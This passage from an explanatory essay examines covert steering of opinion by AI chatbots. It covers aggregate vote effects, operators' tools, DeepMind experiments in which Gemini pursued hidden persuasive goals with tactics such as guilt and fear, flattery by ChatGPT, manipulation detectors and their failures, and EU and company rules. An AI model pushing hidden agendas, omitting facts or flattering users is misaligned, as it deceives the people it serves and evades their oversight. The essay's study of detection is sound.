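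1 / √10,000 = 0.01 point.

Now suppose all 100 million people use one AI system, and it moves each of them one point towards rent control. The average shift is one point, a hundred times as large as before, although no individual has moved further.

Suppose 1 percent of people are at each point from 1 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes for rent control. The single system moves the million people at 50 up to 51, which turns an even split into 51 to 49. With the separate advisers, about half a million people cross the midpoint in each direction, which typically leaves a net change of only 10,000 votes.

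In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives a similar example of an evenly divided electorate in which somebody influences each voter by a fraction of a percent. He also describes "stochastic manipulation", which barely changes what any one person is likely to do but has a real effect on a population. If a system raises each voter's chance of backing a candidate from 50 to 50.5 percent, its power over that voter on Dahl's measure is only 0.005. Across 100 million voters, it would gain the candidate about 500,000 votes, though nobody could identify which voters it had swayed.

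### What makes the shift smaller

The figure of a million votes depends on everyone using the system, shifting their views by the same amount and still holding the new view on polling day. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Net number crossing the midpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Only one person in ten uses the system | 100,000 |
| Half the users resist the slant completely | 500,000 |
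| Three users in four return to their old view before the vote | 250,000 |
| Three equally popular systems each lean in a random direction | 1,000,000 if all three lean the same way (a one in four chance), otherwise about 333,000 |
| Opinion is polarised, with only 0.2 percent of people at each point near the middle | 200,000 |

Several of these could easily hold at once. If one person in ten uses the system, half of those users resist, and three quarters of the rest revert, then 12,500 people cross the midpoint. That would matter only in a very close vote.

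Rival systems offer less protection if they share a slant, which is plausible because their developers train them on similar text by similar methods. But human advisers aren't independent either. They read the same newspapers and take the same professional exams. If the correlation between any two of *n* advisers is ρ, the typical average shift is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 10,000 advisers, a correlation of just 0.01 raises their overall shift from 0.01 point to about 0.1 point. The single system's shift is then ten times as large as theirs, instead of a hundred times.

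A system may also lean one way on rent and the other way on policing, so that its slants partly cancel out. If an election depends on 25 equally important topics and the system leans one point in a random direction on each, the typical overall lean is 1/√25, or 0.2 point. But in a referendum on rent control, no other topic can offset the slant.

Some experiments found shifts of at least one point immediately after people used an AI tool. Nobody knows whether ordinary use produces a lasting shift of that size.

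### Patterns that no user can see

A newspaper's readers, rivals and critics can all read the same edition. Even when the editor ignored the plating works in his town, an outsider could look through a year of back issues for the missing story. Chatbot users each get their own answer in private and don't know what the others were told.

Suppose 100,000 charity workers describe their situation to a chatbot and ask whether to request a pay rise. It advises 60,000 to wait a year, whereas careful human advisers with the same details would have told 50,000 to wait. The chatbot gives each worker true and relevant reasons, such as her charity's poor results or a grant that ends in March. She can ask for the opposite case and show the advice to a colleague. Her conversation would probably pass the tests of publicity, contestability and independence, but if everyone follows the advice, 10,000 fewer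 workers will ask for a rise than if the human advisers had advised them.

If a trade magazine told all its readers to wait, a union would probably reply within the week, but it can't reply to advice it has never seen. The workers can't easily complain either, because most of those told to wait would have heard the same from a human adviser, and nobody can identify the 10,000 who wouldn't have.

This is awkward for any system of redress that starts with an individual complaint. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that laws built around individual rights to transparency, challenge and redress are poorly suited to dealing with the combined effects of AI on what a society knows. A right to an explanation, for example, would get each worker an explanation of her own answer but would not show her the combined effect of everyone's answers.

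The company could count the answers in its own records, while outsiders would have to collect a sample. But a count alone can't show that anything is wrong. If 60,000 of these charities really couldn't afford a rise, the chatbot's advice was right and the human advisers were too optimistic. Anyone checking the pattern therefore also needs an independent assessment of what the workers should have been told.

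### Do chatbots have power over their users?

If the company never meant to discourage pay claims, it may seem odd to say that anyone exercised power. Lukes allowed for power without intention, and Lazar applies a similar idea to computing. He starts from Dahl's definition and says that power can work by changing people's prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. He measures this power in three ways:

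- degree: how large and reliable the effects on a person are
- scope: how much of the person's life they cover
- concentration: how many people are subject to the same power.

A chatbot may have only slight power over each user's opinions, but that power is extremely concentrated when one system talks with hundreds of millions of people. The scope of that power is also growing. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that remembers people's preferences from earlier conversations and can book restaurants, order groceries and draft emails for them.

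Lazar argues that companies can't avoid this power by being neutral. A system that selects and summarises information has to treat some of it as more important, and people disagree about what is important. So its designers shape what users learn, even if they don't want to influence anyone.

It is less clear whether the power belongs to the company or the chatbot. Lazar accepts that a system is only a tool if it applies fixed rules or if the people who run it effectively control it. But he thinks a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems with power over their users, and adds that they don't need to be conscious or morally responsible to have it.

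Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Their claim is about how these systems function. They point out that we already treat companies as actors because of their position and effects, even though companies aren't human either.

OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 suggests that the company still holds most of the power. It hadn't planned those replies and couldn't have supervised each conversation, but it quickly began to withdraw the update that caused them. That looks like effective control over what hundreds of millions of people hear. Calling the chatbot an actor in its own right could also give the company an excuse.

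However, a company has to notice a problem to control it. Users could see that ChatGPT was flattering them and complained, but no charity worker would notice that 60 percent of people had heard "wait" when 50 percent should have. A company might leave such a slant in place for years without knowing. Lazar's description fits that case better, since nobody is really controlling the effect.

An honest chatbot that changes minds with good evidence has power over its users without manipulating them. Lazar argues that even well-used power needs justifying, because it can limit people's freedom, put them in an unequal relationship and take shared decisions out of their hands. He therefore asks who exercises it and by what procedure, as well as for what purpose. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on most phones. It protected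 privacy but couldn't feed information to the officials who were tracing contacts by hand. Lazar thinks the decision belonged to public health authorities, even if the companies made the right one. Similarly, even if a chatbot gives a fair summary of the arguments about rent control, a company's staff will have decided what counts as fair for a very large part of the public.

### What operators could do on purpose

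A company that did want to steer people would have tools that no newspaper owner has had. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, observe that people think of themselves as prompting a language model, but that models "prompt back", because a reply can influence what the user asks next. A writing assistant can also pull people's sentences towards a preferred opinion, much as the "snap to grid" setting in design software pulls a line to the nearest mark on a grid.

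Chaudhary and Penn worry most about combining several techniques. An operator could:

1. put a language model between people and most of the information they use
2. try out messages on simulated people, which is cheap (one set of simulations cost $29)
3. have the model choose its replies to carry out a plan
4. adjust the replies according to how each user reacts.

Chaudhary and Penn's example of planned conversation is Cicero, a system that Meta announced in 2022. It plays at a human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. One part of Cicero works out a strategy, and another writes messages to the other players to advance that strategy. Chaudhary and Penn suggest that the opinionated autocomplete could work similarly, refining its suggestions until the writer's opinion began to change.

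The parts exist, but this argument doesn't show that they would work together on the public. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a winner, and its players expect one another to scheme. Chaudhary and Penn also cite evidence that simulated people can respond differently from real ones. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to answer nuanced survey questions as though only one answer were correct. But an operator with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need simulated people. It could give different replies to different users and compare the results, much as websites already do with advertisements.

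### Reasons for doubt

People have overestimated new methods of persuasion before. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using Facebook data to aim political messages at people according to their personalities. Chaudhary and Penn acknowledge that researchers have doubted both the science behind such targeting and its success. They think language models could make it work better, but that is a prediction. In the rent control example, small effects are enough to matter, but they have to be real and lasting, because an effect that typically disappears within a week won't last longer when it is repeated across 100 million conversations.

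Users also choose what to ask. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42 percent of those who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions. In 27 markets, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 percent, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. People may exaggerate how often they check. Chatbot news is most popular with people who already follow the news closely, and they have other sources to compare it with.

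This is good evidence against treating users as passive, and it makes a large effect through news unlikely for now. But a follow-up question goes to the same system, so it can't reveal a slant that runs through all the answers. A third of users asked chatbots how reliable a news source was. Users who come to depend on a chatbot for that will have trouble using those sources to check the chatbot.

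A common source can also make errors easier to correct. If thousands of doctors share an outdated belief about a drug, each has to unlearn it, whereas a company can correct its chatbot for everyone at once. A small improvement in accuracy adds up across hundreds of millions of people, just as a small slant could add up to a million votes.

But people who all rely on one source also make the same mistakes. Condorcet, who described voting cycles, showed why this matters for groups. Suppose 101 people vote on a question of fact, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all repeat the answer of a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, each person is right far more often, but the majority is now right only 90 percent of the time.

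Real people's errors aren't independent, so a real majority would be right less than 98 percent of the time, and the chatbot would do better by comparison. A chatbot that was right 99 percent of the time would beat even the ideal majority. On questions such as a drug's side effects, that might be a good reason to rely on it. But whether to have rent control depends partly on what people value, and no accuracy score can show that everyone should move one point in the same direction.

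## How can covert steering by AI be detected, and what do the rules forbid?

A user who suspects that a chatbot is steering her can't find out by rereading the conversation, because every answer may look reasonable on its own. Researchers can give a system a hidden goal, so that they know which way it is steering and can measure its effect on the people who talk to it.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

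Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India, with one experiment in each country on public policy, one on investments and one on health supplements.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then put them at random into one of three groups:

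- The card group read six short cards that favoured one side.
- The hidden-goal group chatted with Gemini, which had instructions to win them over to one side but not to invent facts or deceive them.
- The tactics group also chatted with a Gemini that had a hidden goal, but its instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

After at least five exchanges, or after the cards, participants gave their view again. They could then give up some of their bonus payment to act on it, for example by donating to a campaign or trying a supplement. The campaigns, investment funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.

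The study measured how many people moved towards the side that the cards or the model favoured. It separately measured how often Gemini's replies contained any of eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the user's surroundings, and sowing doubt about the user's perception. Another language model counted these tactics, and only in the policy conversations.

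These percentages come from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who started out on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: switched preference | 46% | 41% | 55% |
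| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 percent when it only had a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates, and the gap between 46 and 49 percent could easily be chance. But with supplements, people were significantly more likely to switch when the model was told to use tactics. How often a model uses tactics therefore doesn't reliably predict how many people will change their minds.

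Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned another group. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

The comparison with the cards is harder to interpret because nobody in the experiments talked to a version of Gemini that had no hidden goal. Some of the difference may come from being able to ask questions, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may have helped people engage with the details of the investments. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

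The results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, although their existing views strengthened less. A company that tests a model only on Americans could miss effects in other countries.

The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The language model that counted them was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Experts and ordinary raters also hardly agreed with each other on such cases, so the model isn't the only source of uncertainty.

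### What this design can't detect

All eight tactics are things a model can put into a reply. Suppose a chatbot gives the charity's staff five sound reasons to wait before asking for a pay rise but never mentions the £80,000 reserve. Its answer would score zero because it contains no guilt, fear or false urgency.

Comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the omission either. Akbulut and colleagues gave everyone one-sided information, including the people who read cards. If the cards also left out the reserve, both groups of staff might drop their claim at the same rate, and the experiment would show no effect. Researchers could fix this by adding a group that gets complete information.

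The design also fixes the agenda in advance. Participants came to discuss a policy, a pair of funds or a health problem, so the results can't show whether a chatbot would have steered them away from raising that topic.

Slow changes in what people want are even harder to study. Dean's manager discouraged him for nine years, whereas these participants had one conversation and answered questions immediately afterwards. Researchers also have a duty to tell participants that they were deceived, and once they do, they can no longer observe how the influence would have developed. To follow participants for months, researchers would have to delay telling them, which an ethics committee might well refuse.

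### Predicting changes of belief

If counting tactics doesn't show how much people change, researchers could try to predict the change directly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Participants asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling risky investments or making users dependent on it. In others, it had a hidden incentive meant to help the user, or no hidden incentive.

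The researchers then ran existing manipulation detectors on the transcripts. The detectors' results barely correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. A general rating of how persuasive the conversation was correlated slightly better, at 0.14.

Four language models did better when they received the transcript and the person's original rating and had to predict the new one. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, but the best model was still wrong by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs had moved by an average of just under 16 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have been almost as accurate by that measure.

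Even a perfect prediction of belief change wouldn't identify manipulation. The charity's honest accounts changed what the staff believed, so a good predictor would flag them along with the talk of loyalty. Predictions could help an auditor choose which conversations to read, but the auditor would still have to judge what caused the change. A chatbot can also keep a topic from coming up without changing any belief, and the predictor would miss that.

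### Warning users as they talk

Detection could help users most if it reached them before they made up their minds. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that flags manipulative replies. After the chatbot's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, suspect replies carry a small tag. Clicking a tag highlights the suspect phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be working and the hidden incentive it may serve.

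The researchers asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. The flags reduced the average shift in people's beliefs towards that goal by 78 percent, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale.

This is much more encouraging than the experiments with biased autocomplete, where warnings made no difference. The flags may have worked better because they showed people particular phrases and the chatbot's goal. But people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds, so the actual reduction may be smaller than the reported one.

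A bigger problem with using the flags outside the laboratory is that they came from the chatbot's written plan, in which it had to choose a tactic and an incentive before each reply. A system that has learned to steer people by training on their ratings may have no such plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two researchers who labelled 100 replies was only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11, so the team abandoned the attempt.

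The study also didn't test the interface on an honest chatbot, where frequent false alarms might make people reject good advice. People may also feel safe continuing to use a flagged chatbot, a risk Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". About 40 percent of the replies from users who saw the flags showed no resistance.

### Comparing answers to many users

None of these methods is good at finding omissions, which may show up only when someone compares a large number of answers. An auditor could do this in three steps:

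1. Ask people who know the subject, including those with a grievance, what a fair answer should mention.
2. Have simulated users put the same question to the chatbot many times, changing one detail, such as whether the user rents or owns a home.
3. Count how often each item on the list appears for each kind of user.

Suppose a chatbot mentions a heating grant in 55 percent of its answers to owners and 45 percent of its answers to tenants. If an auditor collects 100 answers of each kind, chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 7 points, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence that the chatbot treats the two groups differently. With 1,000 of each, chance typically shifts the gap by about 2 points, so a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be an accident.

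The gap may still be justified, for example if many tenants can't claim the grant. Comparing groups also won't reveal an option that the chatbot never mentions to anyone, but the independent list can if the people who wrote it thought of that option.

Simulated users cost less than real participants, but they can distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with language models playing the participants. When told to use manipulative tactics, Gemini did so in 64.5 percent of replies to simulated participants, compared with 30.3 percent of replies to real people. When given only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3 percent and 8.8 percent of replies, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. An auditor can therefore use simulated users to find suspicious patterns, but shouldn't assume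 that real users see them equally often.

Unlike the experiments with people, the simulations also tested Gemini, for comparison, with instructions to help the user reach a decision and no side to promote. It used the tactics in only 1.9 percent of those replies.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. As Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, this part of the law has applied since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), it is illegal to sell, supply or use an AI system if three conditions hold:

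- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to other people.

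A regulator doesn't have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough for the second condition. The word "purposefully" in the first condition is harder to apply to a system that learned its methods from users' ratings.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Pingen, in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes that they are non-binding. According to DLA Piper (2025), they are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the Act and help companies comply with it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

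The ban requires significant harm, so much covert steering falls outside it. A chatbot might do what the financial adviser did and list a savings account first because the bank pays for the position. Hiding the payment could well count as deceptive, and clients do choose a worse account. But they lose £100 a year, which hardly seems significant. If the same method cost people most of their pensions, the ban would be much more likely to apply.

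Another reason agenda control fits the law badly is that the technique must cause people to take a decision, and staff who never think of asking for a rise haven't obviously taken one. A regulator could argue that staying silent is a decision and that a misleading omission is a deceptive technique. That argument is plausible when the chatbot's answer creates a false impression, such as that there is no money, but weaker when the chatbot just keeps talking about other things.

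The ban would also be hard to apply to most gradual changes in what people want. By the time a user acts on her new taste, she may know all the relevant facts and sincerely want what she chooses. The regulator would have to show that the system had impaired her ability to decide, and what she would have chosen without it. Lukes thought researchers needed this same counterfactual, and it is no easier to establish in court. The ban could apply in an extreme case, for instance if a chatbot made someone so dependent on it over several months that he gave up medical treatment.

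Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act, like the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue for looking at the process too, because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release and because that behaviour might help predict its effects on people, although their own results give little support to the second reason. Their experiments also count outcomes that fall short of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", but it is unclear whether a million losses of £100 would count as significant when one doesn't.

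According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act also doesn't cover research, development or testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is sensible, since studies of manipulation need manipulative models. But it means the ban applies to the finished product and not to the training that led it to steer people. National authorities then have to detect the steering with the same imperfect methods as everyone else. If they do, they can fine the company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

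### What AI companies forbid

Companies' own rules can cover forms of influence that are too minor or too hard to prove for the law to address. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's Model Spec as a public framework for how its models should behave. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as a principle. The rule on agendas is unusually clear about agenda control because it treats selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering.

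*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) plays a similar role for Anthropic's model, Claude. Under it, Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude also shouldn't pursue hidden agendas or create false impressions through selective framing. Under the constitution's version of the publicity test, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

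Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, covers what a model is capable of rather than how it should treat each user. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Models that reach the threshold need extra safeguards, but the framework doesn't require a chatbot to disclose anything to its users. Akbulut and colleagues developed their experiments partly for this framework, and Google DeepMind published earlier results in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro.

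The table applies the law and the three companies' rules to three kinds of covert steering.

| | A hidden payment puts a worse savings account first | Answers about heating never mention a grant | Months of flattery leave a user dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Applies only if the losses are significant | Doubtful, unless users are misled and seriously harmed | Applies only if serious harm is likely |
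| OpenAI's Model Spec | Forbidden if this counts as steering with an agenda | Forbidden if the omission serves an agenda | Forbidden as sycophancy |
| Claude's constitution | Forbidden if the order gives a false impression | Forbidden if the answer is meant to give a false impression | Forbidden if it exploits a weakness or works against the user's interests |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Too small to matter | Too small to matter, unless it is part of something much larger | Matters only if the model could do this at a scale that causes severe harm |

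OpenAI's rules for its models and Anthropic's rules for Claude cover more of these cases than the law does, but both are hard to apply when nobody intends the omission. A chatbot that leaves out the grant because its training data rarely mentioned it has no agenda and isn't trying to mislead anyone, but tenants still lose the money.

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may also have its own agenda. OpenAI says developers and users can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, within limits it sets. Its promise to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour covers its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so someone using a bank's chatbot may not know what instructions the bank has added.

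The companies mostly check their own compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. Outsiders can question a model as often as they like, but they can't see how the company trained it or read other people's conversations. Publishing the rules still helps, because anyone who catches ChatGPT pushing an agenda can show that OpenAI hasn't kept its commitment.

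Neither company claims that its models always follow its rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the document's ideals, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, makes the more basic objection that, in the version he reviewed, OpenAI's instructions outranked those from developers and users, and nothing stood above OpenAI to guard the system. This matters for covert steering because the company that writes the rules could also want to steer people. It can change the rules, and users have to trust it to tell them when it does.

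### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Users would depend less on companies' promises if they had a right they could enforce. Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. His definition of manipulation centres on people's capacity for reflective choice. As a moral right, the right not to be manipulated would apply to governments as well as companies.

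Sunstein is more cautious about turning it into law. Judges would have to decide which advertisements, sales pitches and political speeches failed to respect people's capacity to choose, and a general ban could easily be too vague or too broad. He therefore prefers to start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden charges. A customer who learns about a fee only on the last page of a booking has lost something specific, and a court can see how it happened.

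This approach would probably work well against trickery at the moment of purchase. It could cover a chatbot that invents a deadline to hurry someone into buying a ticket, or one that hides who is paying for its recommendations. Consumer agencies could test for both without having to establish what anyone was thinking.

It would do much less about manipulation through agendas and preferences. To enforce a right in court, people generally have to know that someone has violated it. A user whose chatbot never mentions the heating grant doesn't know about the omission, and a user who has come to share the chatbot's tastes may not feel wronged.

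Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right suggests a further objection. If she is right, the law could protect those other rights directly, through rules on fraud, privacy and unfair contracts, without creating a new right. Sunstein could reply that existing fraud rules miss some tricks that cost people money but involve no false statement. For a slant that shows up only across many answers, though, a duty to let independent auditors sample the answers would do more than either proposal, because people can't object to the pattern until someone finds it.
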